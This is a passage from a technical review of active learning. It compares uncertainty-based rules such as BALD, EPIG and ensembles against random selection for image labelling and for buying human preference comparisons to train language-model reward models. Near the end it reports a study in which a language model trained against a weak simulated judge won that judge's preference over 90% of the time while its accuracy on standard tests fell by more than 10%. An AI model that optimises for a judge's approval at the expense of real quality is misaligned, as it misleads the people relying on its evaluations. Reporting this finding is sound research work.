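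The answer is convincing about the definition but less convincing about active learning. In Young's example, BALD scores input 0 at zero and input 1 at one bit, so a learner with both in its pool would correctly request the label for input 1 first. The problem arises when the pool comes from the same source as the training data. Dietterich's working definition fixes the measured features and the labelling process but not where the inputs come from. It also holds, but it has to be read with the collectable data in mind.

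Young goes on to give an exact formula for what an observation $Z$ is worth. With $J$ for the hidden state and $Y_*$ for the label to be predicted, the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty is

$$\underbrace{I(J; Z \mid D)}_{\text{information gained}} - \underbrace{I(J; Z \mid Y_*, D)}_{\text{redundancy}}.$$

BALD measures the first term. The second is the information about the hidden state that $Z$ would still provide to someone who already knew the target's label, so it doesn't help to predict that label. It accounts for 1.145 of the quarry sample's 1.151 nats and 0.259 of the field sample's 0.347. Subtracting it leaves EPIG scores of 0.006 and 0.087. This subtraction gives the EPIG score whenever labels are independent of one another once the hidden state is known, as they are in the models of Bickford Smith and colleagues.

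Without that assumption the value can be negative. This happens, for example, when $J$ and $Y_*$ are independent random bits and a sensor reports only whether they are equal. Before the report, knowing $J$ doesn't help predict $Y_*$, so none of the uncertainty about $Y_*$ is epistemic. After the report, knowing $J$ is enough to determine $Y_*$, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Young proves that ordinary training data can have a similar effect on a Gaussian process when the hidden state is the choice between two kernels that differ only outside the sampled range. In his simulation, the epistemic term at a point just outside that range rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 nats with 32.

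Young describes such data as worth at most zero, but additional data cannot raise the *total* uncertainty on average. In the sensor example, the total stays at one bit and only its label changes. In the Gaussian process example, Young counts uncertainty about the shape of the function as aleatoric because it remains when the kernel is known. The new observations reduce this uncertainty, and the part due to the kernel grows by no more than the rest shrinks. A user who cares about the prediction may therefore still gain from data that the formula values below zero.

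Young's findings about ensembles are more troubling for practice. The first concerns networks trained on many tasks drawn from the same source, like the prior-fitted networks above. In the two-input example, the best single answer at input 1 is 50%, because the hidden bit differs from task to task and can't be determined from the data. Good training brings every ensemble member to that answer, so their disagreement vanishes. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with 90% reliable labels. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensemble estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after three thousand times as much training.

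The second result concerns models with more parameters than data points, trained once on a single data set, which is closer to how most people use ensembles. For linear models Young derives the ensemble's variance at a new input exactly:

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_* \rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_*$ is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data and $\alpha$ is the spread of the random starting weights. The formula does respond to unfamiliar directions, as one would want. But its scale comes from a setting that engineers choose to make training run smoothly, and doubling that setting quadruples the reported uncertainty. Ensembles of 256 linear models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. They agreed with the true uncertainty only where the starting spread happened to equal the spread of the prior.

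In the linear case, only the scale of the variance is wrong, so active learning that ranks candidates by variance is unaffected. When all the members have converged on 50%, the ranking is lost because they don't disagree at either input 0 or input 1. BALD computed from that ensemble therefore gives both inputs the same score and can't identify the one whose label would settle the question. Young's experiments are small and synthetic, and he places practical ensembles somewhere between these two extremes. He also cites earlier work on a partial fix that draws each member's starting weights from the prior and pulls the member toward them during training, so that the members behave like samples from the posterior.

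## Labelling images: uncertainty against random choice

Researchers usually test a selection rule against random choice, which needs no uncertainty estimate and produces a training set with the same mix of images as the pool. If a model reaches 5% error with 300 chosen labels or with 800 random ones, the rule has saved 500 labels. The saving also depends on how well the researchers trained both models, whether the models could also learn from unlabelled images, and which labels they counted. Results on images published between 2017 and 2021 ranged from a saving of more than half the labels to no saving over random choice.

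### Digits and skin lesions

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) applied BALD and several other rules to convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images. They estimated uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that are already labelled, so a program could supply the labels in place of a person. They started with 20 labelled digits. In each of 100 rounds, they added the 10 highest-scoring images from the pool and retrained the network from its initial weights. The table gives the number of images each rule needed, averaged over three runs.

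| Selection rule | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Highest entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

The variation ratio is one minus the probability of the most likely class. It needed 65% fewer labels than random choice to reach 5% error, and BALD needed 60% fewer. Highest entropy came close to BALD, as one would expect if few digits are truly ambiguous. The mean standard deviation also responds to disagreement, since it measures how much the class probabilities vary between dropout passes, but it needed only 17% fewer labels.

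These counts leave out 100 labelled images that Gal and colleagues used to tune a training setting. A real project would have to label those too, and adding them to the counts for both methods lowers the best saving from 65% to 58%.

Gal and colleagues also ran three of the rules with an ordinary network that used dropout only during training. The versions with Monte Carlo dropout learned faster and ended more accurate, and Gal and colleagues credit this to better uncertainty estimates. However, those versions also averaged over dropout passes for their test predictions, which may account for some of the difference regardless of which images were chosen for labelling.

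In a comparison that anticipated a later criticism, Gal and colleagues also set their results beside nine published results for semi-supervised methods, which train on the unlabelled images too. With 1,000 labels, and 5,000 more for tuning, their own model had an error of 4.66% with random choice and 1.64% with the variation ratio. The semi-supervised methods used 1,000 random labels. Six of the nine results were worse than the variation ratio's, with errors from 2.40% to 5.73%, and three were better. Two of those three came from a method called the ladder network, which had an error of 1.53% in the version most like Gal and colleagues' model and 0.84% in its full version. On this data set, then, the best methods of learning from the unlabelled images did at least as well as choosing which ones to label.

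The second test was closer to real use. The ISIC 2016 collection holds 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 are malignant. Gal and colleagues set aside 100 malignant and 100 benign images for testing and began training with 20 malignant and 80 benign ones. That left a pool of 600 images, only 53 of them malignant. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and in each round they added 100 images from the pool to the training set, chosen either by BALD or at random.

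They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. BALD reached a good AUC sooner than random choice and found more of the malignant images in each round. This is evidence of a gain, but its size is hard to estimate because they plotted curves without counting the labels saved, and the AUC varied widely between their two random test sets.

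After four rounds, BALD's model also had a higher AUC than one trained on the whole pool, which scored 0.71 on one test set and 0.75 on the other. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD avoided images with unreliable labels. The larger share of malignant images in BALD's training set may also have helped.

The variation ratio was the best rule on digits but failed on the lesions because it gave every image in the pool the same score. Anyone who chose a rule based on the digit results would in effect have been picking lesion images at random.

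### Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to classify pictures of galaxies by answering questions online, such as whether a galaxy is smooth or has features like a disc. One round of the project, Galaxy Zoo 2, took about 60 million answers and 14 months to cover 304,122 galaxies. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, trained a network to predict the volunteers' answers and used BALD to choose which galaxies to show them.

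Volunteers often disagree, so the label for a galaxy is a vote count. Walmsley and colleagues assume that some fraction $\rho$ of all possible volunteers would answer "featured". If $N$ of them see the galaxy, the number $k$ who give that answer follows a binomial distribution:

$$p(k \mid \rho, N) = \binom{N}{k}\rho^{k}(1-\rho)^{N-k}.$$

The network estimates $\rho$ from the picture, and training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the observed vote counts. This lets the network learn from questions that only ten people answered, while giving more weight to a galaxy with 40 votes than to one with 10.

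BALD then measures how much the vote count would reveal about the network's weights. Suppose half of the dropout passes predict $\rho = 0.2$ and the other half predict 0.8. With 40 volunteers, these predictions imply counts near 8 and near 32, which almost never overlap, so the votes would show which half is right. The score is close to 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits for a single vote. If every pass predicts 0.5, the score is zero however many people vote, so BALD doesn't select a galaxy for labelling just because volunteers would disagree about it.

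Walmsley and colleagues tested this in simulations that revealed a galaxy's old Galaxy Zoo 2 votes once it was selected for labelling. For the smooth-or-featured question, they started with 256 random galaxies and added 128 per round. For the harder question of whether a galaxy has a bar (a band of stars across its centre), they doubled both numbers. BALD did better than random choice in all four runs of each simulation. At its greatest advantage, it matched the performance of random choice with 256 new galaxies instead of 640 on the first question, and 1,280 instead of 2,048 on bars.

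Those are 60% and 38% fewer galaxies, or 43% and 30% fewer if the random starting galaxies are counted. The advantage was temporary, as both methods had reached similar accuracy by about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for bars. Walmsley and colleagues suspect that their fairly small network could not learn much more from additional data.

Part of the gain came from correcting an imbalance. Most galaxies in the collection are smooth and have no bar, so a random sample contains few featured or barred ones. BALD chose these far more often without being instructed to, much as it had found the malignant lesions.

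The project began using the method with live volunteers in June 2019, partway through a survey of about 314,000 galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) estimates that collecting 40 votes for each galaxy would have taken around eight years. Under the new system, the galaxies with the highest BALD scores got 40 votes and the rest got at least 5. Across the whole survey, volunteers gave 7.5 million classifications, about 40% fewer than the 12.6 million needed for 40 per galaxy.

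That 40% is little evidence of BALD's value, because giving many galaxies 5 votes instead of 40 saves the same number of votes whichever galaxies they are. The choice of galaxies affects how accurate the network becomes, but the live project did not test this against random choice in a controlled comparison. The final networks were about 99% accurate on every question when volunteers largely agreed. Over all galaxies, Walmsley and colleagues estimated that the networks were about as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question.

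Live use also involved compromises that the simulation did not. The BALD scores came only from the smooth-or-featured question, although the final networks also had to predict answers to questions about bars, spiral arms and mergers. The team calculated the scores with the 2019 network design, then used the resulting labels to train the design that produced the final catalogue, which was still in development when the scores were calculated.

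### Choosing by the true epistemic error

When active learning fails, either the uncertainty estimate or the whole approach of selecting by uncertainty may be at fault. Experiments on real photographs can't show which, because nobody knows the photographs' true class probabilities. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) therefore uses artificial images for which those probabilities can be computed.

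They used normalising flows, which are networks that turn random noise into images through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a flow can also compute the exact probability density $p(x \mid y)$ of any image $x$ in the class $y$ it was built for. Khorasani and colleagues trained one flow for each class of real photographs, froze the flows, and generated new images from them. For these images, Bayes' rule gives the true class probabilities:

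$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,\pi_{y'}},$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of images that belong to class $y$. If a classifier outputs the probabilities $q$ and the true ones are $p$, its expected log loss on an image splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. It differs from the mutual information in BALD, which measures disagreement between plausible models and can be computed without knowing the true probabilities.

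Khorasani and colleagues compared three rules for selecting images to label: random choice, highest entropy, and largest true epistemic error. The images were generated from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels. With the same number of labels, selecting by epistemic error raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same performance in the middle of the learning curve. Selecting by epistemic error also beat random choice.

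A two-class example, with "dog" and "cat", shows why no practical rule can count on gains this large. Entropy and epistemic error are in bits.

| Image | True chance of "dog" | Classifier's output for "dog" | Entropy of output | Epistemic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous animal | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear dog, classifier undecided | 99% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Clear dog, classifier sure it is a cat | 99% | 1% | 0.08 | 6.50 |

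Entropy gives the same rank to the ambiguous animal and the dog the classifier is undecided about, though a good ensemble could distinguish them. The most valuable image to label is the dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat, but entropy ranks it last. An ensemble would detect the error only if some of its members classified the image correctly. The exact rule ranks this image first because it uses the true probabilities, but anyone who already had those would not need to buy labels.

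Khorasani and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that entropy does not separate noise from ignorance. This is probably only part of the explanation. The average aleatoric uncertainty of these images was 0.10 nats, so at most about one in seven could be a 50/50 case. It may have mattered more that the exact rule can find mistakes the model makes confidently, which an estimate made from the model's own outputs can do only to a small extent.

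They describe the result as an upper bound on what uncertainty-based active learning can achieve. The bound is informal. The exact rule scores each image separately, so it ignores duplicates and how much a label would help with other images. A rule that considers other images, such as EPIG, could in principle do better. The exact rule helped little on an easier set with three classes of animal faces. It lowered accuracy at first, while it was collecting difficult images, and all the methods ended at about 97–98%.

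The published ratios can't be used to predict gains on real photographs either. A gain 1.6 times as large could mean 16 percentage points instead of 10, or 1.6 instead of 1. The baseline for the 1.6 is entropy, which can itself do worse than random choice. The flows also produce somewhat smoother images than real photographs.

### Better training for both sides

In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested whether the advantage over random choice holds when all the models are trained with up-to-date methods. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain the same number of small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They compared random choice with entropy, a five-member ensemble, a rule that predicts the loss on each image, and core-set selection, which picks images so that every unlabelled image has a labelled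 one with similar features. The models started with 5,000 labels and ended with 20,000.

Mittal and colleagues first added data augmentation, which means training the network on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped versions. Without augmentation, every active method beat random choice on CIFAR-10, with the best ahead by 3.2 percentage points. With augmentation, all the methods became much more accurate, and the active ones finished within 0.4 points of each other. Mittal and colleagues still conclude that active learning works with augmentation on CIFAR-10, although the choice of method hardly matters. On CIFAR-100, the best method led random choice by 1.4 points without augmentation. With augmentation, the differences became insignificant and some active methods did worse than random choice.

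Semi-supervised learning made a much larger difference. Mittal and colleagues trained the network to give the same output for differently altered copies of an unlabelled image, while also training it on the labelled images as usual. With 5,000 randomly chosen images labelled, this came close to the accuracy that the active methods reached with 20,000 labelled images of their own choosing. They argue that the comparison is fair because active learning also requires a pool of unlabelled images, which it normally uses only to choose what to label.

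Selecting which images to label can be combined with semi-supervised learning, but selection then added little. On CIFAR-10, the best combination was 0.7 points better than semi-supervised learning with randomly chosen labelled images. On CIFAR-100, the same selection rule had difficulty matching random choice.

With small labelling budgets the results were worse still. Mittal and colleagues added 250 labels at a time for CIFAR-10, up to 2,000, and 500 at a time for CIFAR-100, up to 4,000. No active learning method consistently beat random choice, and some were considerably worse. The best results came from semi-supervised learning with labels for randomly chosen images. They suspect, but did not test, that a few hundred selected images give the network a distorted picture of the data, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra information.

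Mittal and colleagues also tested segmentation, where selection might matter more because each image takes more work to label. Someone has to outline every object in the photograph, which takes about 33 mouse clicks per image. Choosing images by entropy improved the standard accuracy score by 1.1 points over random choice. Semi-supervised training improved the score with randomly chosen images by 4.1 points, and no selection rule improved on that.

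These experiments are nearly seven years old, and the CIFAR network had only 1.5 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But the problem they expose doesn't depend on network size. When a selection rule is tested on a poorly trained model, it can seem to cause an improvement that better training would have provided without extra labels.

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) raise a problem that better training doesn't solve, which is that a practitioner who is paying for labels has to choose one selection rule in advance. Comparing several rules, as a researcher with a fully labelled data set can do, would mean buying the labels that active learning was supposed to save. Lowell and colleagues found that a rule's benefits did not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. The variation ratio's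 success on digits and failure on lesions is a small example of this.

Labelled data often outlast the model that selected them, as in Galaxy Zoo. Lowell and colleagues also trained successor models on data chosen for an earlier model, and these did not consistently beat models trained on randomly chosen data. A random sample isn't tied to any model, so it stays useful when the model changes.

### Images a model cannot learn from

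Selection by uncertainty can also fail because the model is most uncertain about examples it will never learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs, such as what a person is holding. They tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four data sets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. Apart from a slight gain for one simple model on a small set of sports questions, the methods did no better than random choice, and some did worse.

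To find the cause, they trained a model on the entire pool and recorded, for every question, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer during training and how much that probability varied. Both numbers were low for 25–30% of the questions in the best-known data set, which means the model had not learned the correct answers even after seeing them many times.

Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 of these questions from each of the two large data sets and found that all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading a word in the picture, and some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol stands for. Others were too vague to have a single answer or needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers call such groups collective outliers, because each question looks normal by itself but the group differs from the rest of the data.

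The active methods chose these questions heavily in the early rounds and moved on to easier ones only when few were left. If a network can't read, the label "Stop" for one street sign doesn't help it with the next sign, so its uncertainty stays high and the rule keeps selecting more signs. BALD should give low scores to questions that no label can resolve, but the dropout passes kept disagreeing about many of these questions, so their scores stayed high.

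Karamcheti and colleagues then removed questions from the pool, starting with those that had the lowest product of average probability and variation. With half of the pool gone, the active methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice. When they removed 25% or 10%, the advantage was smaller. This is good evidence that the composition of the pool was the cause, although the removed half must have included many questions from outside the 25–30% that the model could not learn. Removing questions this way can't save labels in practice, because computing the average probability and variation requires the label of every question in the pool.

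Two results on pretrained models don't establish that pretraining removes the benefit of active selection. In visual question answering, active methods did worse than random choice on the sports questions with LXMERT, a model pretrained on pictures and text together. But BALD helped with the skin lesions, and that network was pretrained too. Pretraining might still leave less for selection to improve, since a pretrained model needs fewer labels to begin with.

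### Diversity, filtering and budget

Defenders of active learning can reply that many of these experiments used it badly, and a common complaint is about batches. Gal and colleagues added 10 digits per round, while Karamcheti and colleagues added 10% of the pool, which on one data set meant 40,000 questions at once. When examples are scored individually, a batch that large is likely to contain many near-duplicates, which BatchBALD or a term that rewards variety would reduce.

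Selecting for variety alone did not solve the problem in visual question answering. Karamcheti and colleagues included three versions of core-set selection, which ignores the model's uncertainty and selects only for coverage. These versions also kept choosing the collective outliers, because those questions differ from the others. Core-set selection did not consistently beat random choice with small budgets in Mittal and colleagues' experiments either.

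Filtering addresses the outliers more directly. Karamcheti and colleagues propose recomputing their two numbers after each round, using only the questions labelled so far, and training a second model to predict which unlabelled questions are learnable. The selection rule would then skip the rest. They did not test this. A filter must avoid discarding questions that are merely difficult, since active learning is supposed to find those. Filtering also leaves the system unable to answer the outliers, which may be unacceptable if users need it to read signs. In that case they need a model that can read, and choosing different questions to label will not provide one.

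Mittal and colleagues' results suggest choosing at random while labels are few and switching to an uncertainty-based rule later, when the model's estimates are more reliable. But the other experiments show no single label count above which uncertainty-based selection starts to help. On digits, it helped from a start of 20 labels. On galaxies, it helped most in the first few hundred labels and made no difference after a few thousand. On CIFAR-10, it did not reliably help below 2,000, and in visual question answering it did worse than random choice even when the model started with 200,000. Labelling the remaining 200,000 questions raised accuracy by only 2%, so there was little room for any selection rule to improve it.

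## Choosing which human judgements to buy for language models

Image labels usually record a fact, such as which digit someone wrote. Chatbot developers also pay for preferences. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

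Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that making 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. The comparisons are also noisy, with labellers typically agreeing with each other on only 60–75% of them, according to Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. A selection rule therefore has to find the pairs that are informative for the reward model among many on which people simply disagree.

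### Scoring the next pair

Reward models usually turn scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a prediction of 50%, and a reward that is higher by 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged.

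Each reward model in an ensemble predicts its own probability for a pair, and the BALD score is the mutual information between the choice and the members, as it is for images. Suppose there are two members and two candidate pairs. The answers in the first pair are nearly identical, while those in the second differ in substance.

| Pair | Rewards from member 1 | Rewards from member 2 | Chance that the first answer wins | BALD score |
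|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers | 2 and 2 | −2 and −2 | 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| Different answers | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 88% and 12% | 0.47 bits |

As in the first ensemble example, the highest-entropy rule scores the two pairs equally. BALD gives the pair of nearly identical answers a score of zero, because a person's choice between them would not be evidence for one ensemble member over the other.

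A method that estimates uncertainty for each answer separately can do worse than entropy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, computes a range for each answer's reward, then bounds the preference by comparing the highest plausible reward of one answer with the lowest of the other. If each range runs from the lower member's reward to the higher member's, the nearly identical answers could each have a reward between −2 and 2. The largest possible gap is then 4, so the bounds on the preference are 2% and 98%, compared with 12% and 88% for the different answers. A rule that picked the widest bounds would buy the useless comparison first, because it ignores that the two rewards rise and fall together.

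A Bayesian output layer can avoid this problem with a single reward model. *RewardUQ* describes the common version, which keeps the language model frozen and estimates uncertainty only for a small final layer, or head, that turns its features into a reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a head with about 512 parameters and the Laplace approximation. This method finds the best-fitting weights, measures how steeply the loss curves upward around them, and approximates the posterior by a bell curve that is narrow where the curvature is high. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of that bell curve has only 512 rows, but computing the curvature takes a full pass over the comparisons, and their number grows with every round. If the head is linear and $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the two answers, the variance of the reward gap is

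$$(z - z')^\top \Sigma\,(z - z').$$

It goes to zero as the features become equal, so nearly identical answers no longer look uncertain. Other methods use classical experimental design to choose pairs, for example those that shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights as fast as possible. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that the guarantees for these designs mainly cover the worst case and don't adapt to how hard a particular set of preferences is to learn.

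### Members that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Another team had already collected the judgements, so a program could reveal them on request. Each member of the ensemble started as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model, with a new, randomly initialised final layer. Gleave and Irving then fine-tuned each whole network, leaving out a random half of the comparisons and counting the other half twice. The selection rule repeatedly picked one of 16 random comparisons to label, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

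They tried three rules. The first picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. The second picked the one whose predicted probability varied most between members. The third, Thompson sampling, drew a member at random and picked the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none did significantly better than random choice.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model that had been trained on all the human comparisons. They knew this model's exact probabilities, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average probabilities were still well calibrated, so checking calibration would not have revealed that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty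 was weak.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, the effect is easy to describe. Write $g$ for the true reward gap between two answers and $g_m$ for member $m$'s estimate:

$$g_m = g + s + e_m.$$

Here $s$ is an error that all members inherit from the pretrained model, and $e_m$ is the member's own error. Disagreement measures only the spread of $e_m$. Suppose the true gap is −1, so people prefer the first answer 27% of the time. If the shared error is 3 and two members' own errors are −1 and 1, they estimate gaps of 1 and 3, which give probabilities of 73% and 95%. Both members rank the worse answer higher, but the BALD score is only 0.07 bits, so a selection rule would probably skip this pair even though the whole ensemble is wrong about it. Adding members gives a more exact estimate of the spread of $e_m$ but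 does not reveal $s$.

Such an error could arise if the pretrained model computes almost the same features for a summary with the correct date as for one with a false date. Fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons, most of them about other things, might not separate these features in any member of the ensemble.

The experiment does not prove that shared pretraining was the cause. Gleave and Irving had no ensemble of separately pretrained models to compare with. Any rule for choosing comparisons also had little room to help, because even after training on all 92,858 comparisons in the pool, a single reward model of this size agreed with the human choice only 61.8% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. But they contrast their result with earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, whose networks did not start from a pretrained language model. In that work, a similar ensemble saved labels on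 about three quarters of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

### Duplicates within a batch

Melo and colleagues used the same human comparisons two years later and got a more favourable result. Their ensemble was a set of small networks, each with a few million parameters, on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. Since the language model never changed, it had to process each text only once, and all later training used the stored features.

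They bought labels in batches of 320. With plain BALD, they again needed as many Reddit comparisons as with random choice. One reason was the batch problem from the soil example. The pool holds several pairs of summaries for each of about 14,000 posts, and BALD often chose many pairs from the same post. Some posts appeared more than ten times in its first batch.

Melo and colleagues added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of

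$$\text{BALD score} + \beta\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big].$$

$D(x)$ measures how far the prompt $x$ is from its nearest neighbours in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of prompts already chosen from that neighbourhood. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, $d$ is the number of features, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term. After each pick, the program only has to raise the counts of nearby prompts, which takes far less computation than retraining the ensemble.

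BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences between Reddit summaries equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. With 24,000 comparisons it matched a model trained on all 92,858. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31–33% with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while plain BALD still gave none. Tests with one term removed showed that both contributed, so the ensemble's disagreement was useful once the other term prevented duplicates.

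The label counts leave out 33,083 comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. A real project would have to buy such a set too, though a smaller one would probably be enough. They measured how well the reward model predicted human choices but did not train a chatbot with it. They acknowledge that the added term favours nonsensical prompts if these are scattered widely through the feature space. Core-set selection similarly kept choosing unanswerable questions about pictures.

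Duplicates probably do not explain Gleave and Irving's failure, because their rule chose from 16 random comparisons at a time, and those would mostly have come from different posts.

### Comparisons written to order

A rule that selects from a fixed pool can choose only the comparisons already in it. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) removed that limit by having the language model write 100 answers to each prompt and then choosing two of them for comparison. Nobody had judged these answers before, so the researchers simulated the judgements with a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model was built on Gemini Pro, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, the model that wrote the answers.

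Their ensemble had ten small heads on the frozen features of Gemini Nano. They compared several ways of choosing the two answers. Passive exploration takes two answers from the language model without using the reward model. Infomax takes the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. Double Thompson sampling draws one head at random and takes the answer it scores highest among the 100, then draws heads again until one scores a different answer highest, and takes that as the second.

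Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000 comparisons, using about a tenth as many. The best rule that used a single reward model, with no uncertainty estimate, did clearly worse. Infomax started well but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its estimates for answers already known to be poor, which resembles how BALD uses labels on inputs that don't affect the target. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that at least one head rates highest.

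One possible reason the same group of ideas worked here and failed for Gleave and Irving is that a system that only needs to find a good answer can ignore most of the pairs that a general predictor of preferences must get right. The 100 answers per prompt also gave the rule far more pairs to choose from, although generating and scoring the answers takes computation that the label count doesn't include.

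Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model unchanged and had it give whichever of 100 answers had the highest reward. In a March 2026 follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues updated both the reward model and a language model with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. A judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro again made the comparisons in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000.

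Part of that gain came from two changes unrelated to uncertainty. The new system kept comparing answers from its latest version, while the conventional one collected all its comparisons on answers from the original language model. It also used a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing late in training. Asghari and colleagues report that a version with these two features and no uncertainty estimate beat the conventional system. They also predict that a million comparisons under the new method will match a billion under the old one, but this is an extrapolation to 5,000 times as many labels as their conventional system used.

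A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that active selection gave no consistent improvement over random choice in online direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and used several other models as judges. With active selection, each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice.

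We can infer little about ensembles from this result, because the rule did not estimate epistemic uncertainty. It first selected the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Selecting for a large gap avoids nearly identical answers, but it also favours pairs whose order the model already predicts with high confidence. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. The one advantage they found for active selection was on a harmlessness task, where it avoided the severe damage to general abilities that occurred in some of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's training runs with random selection. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

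The source of the judgements differs across these studies, and so does the size of the gain.

| Study | Who judged | Source of the answers | Labels needed with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | people | fixed pool | no fewer than with random choice |
| Melo and colleagues | people | fixed pool | 33% fewer than with random choice on Reddit |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | one model | written during the test | about 90% fewer than with passive exploration |
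| Asghari and colleagues | one model | written during the test | over 90% fewer than with conventional training |
| Oh and colleagues | several models | written during the test | no consistent saving |

Both tenfold savings depend on simulated judges. Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge is realistic in one respect, since it would give the same verdict twice on about 62% of pairs, which is within the range of human agreement. But its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model uses the same formula, whereas people get tired, change their standards and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The same simulated judge graded the final answers, so the savings measure how fast a system learns to produce answers that judge prefers.

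Oh and colleagues show that this can be misleading. When they trained against a weak judge, it preferred the new answers more than 90% of the time in many runs, while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10%. Stronger judges caused less damage. No study in the table measured a tenfold saving with human judges, although this evidence doesn't show that the savings would disappear with them.

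### Making the members disagree

The simplest way to reduce false agreement among ensemble members is to vary their initialization and training data. Gleave and Irving did both, but the correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its error stayed low, and resampling the data made no significant difference. They extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, but if the correlation is low because the members share an error, the improvement should level off before then.

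*RewardUQ* found that the language model's size and initialisation affected results more than anything else, and recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. All the ensemble members can share this starting point, so choosing it is different from varying the members. Its advantage may come from more accurate reward predictions. The study's ranking score gives credit for predictions that are confident and right and penalises those that are confident and wrong, so a better shared model can raise the score without making the members more diverse.

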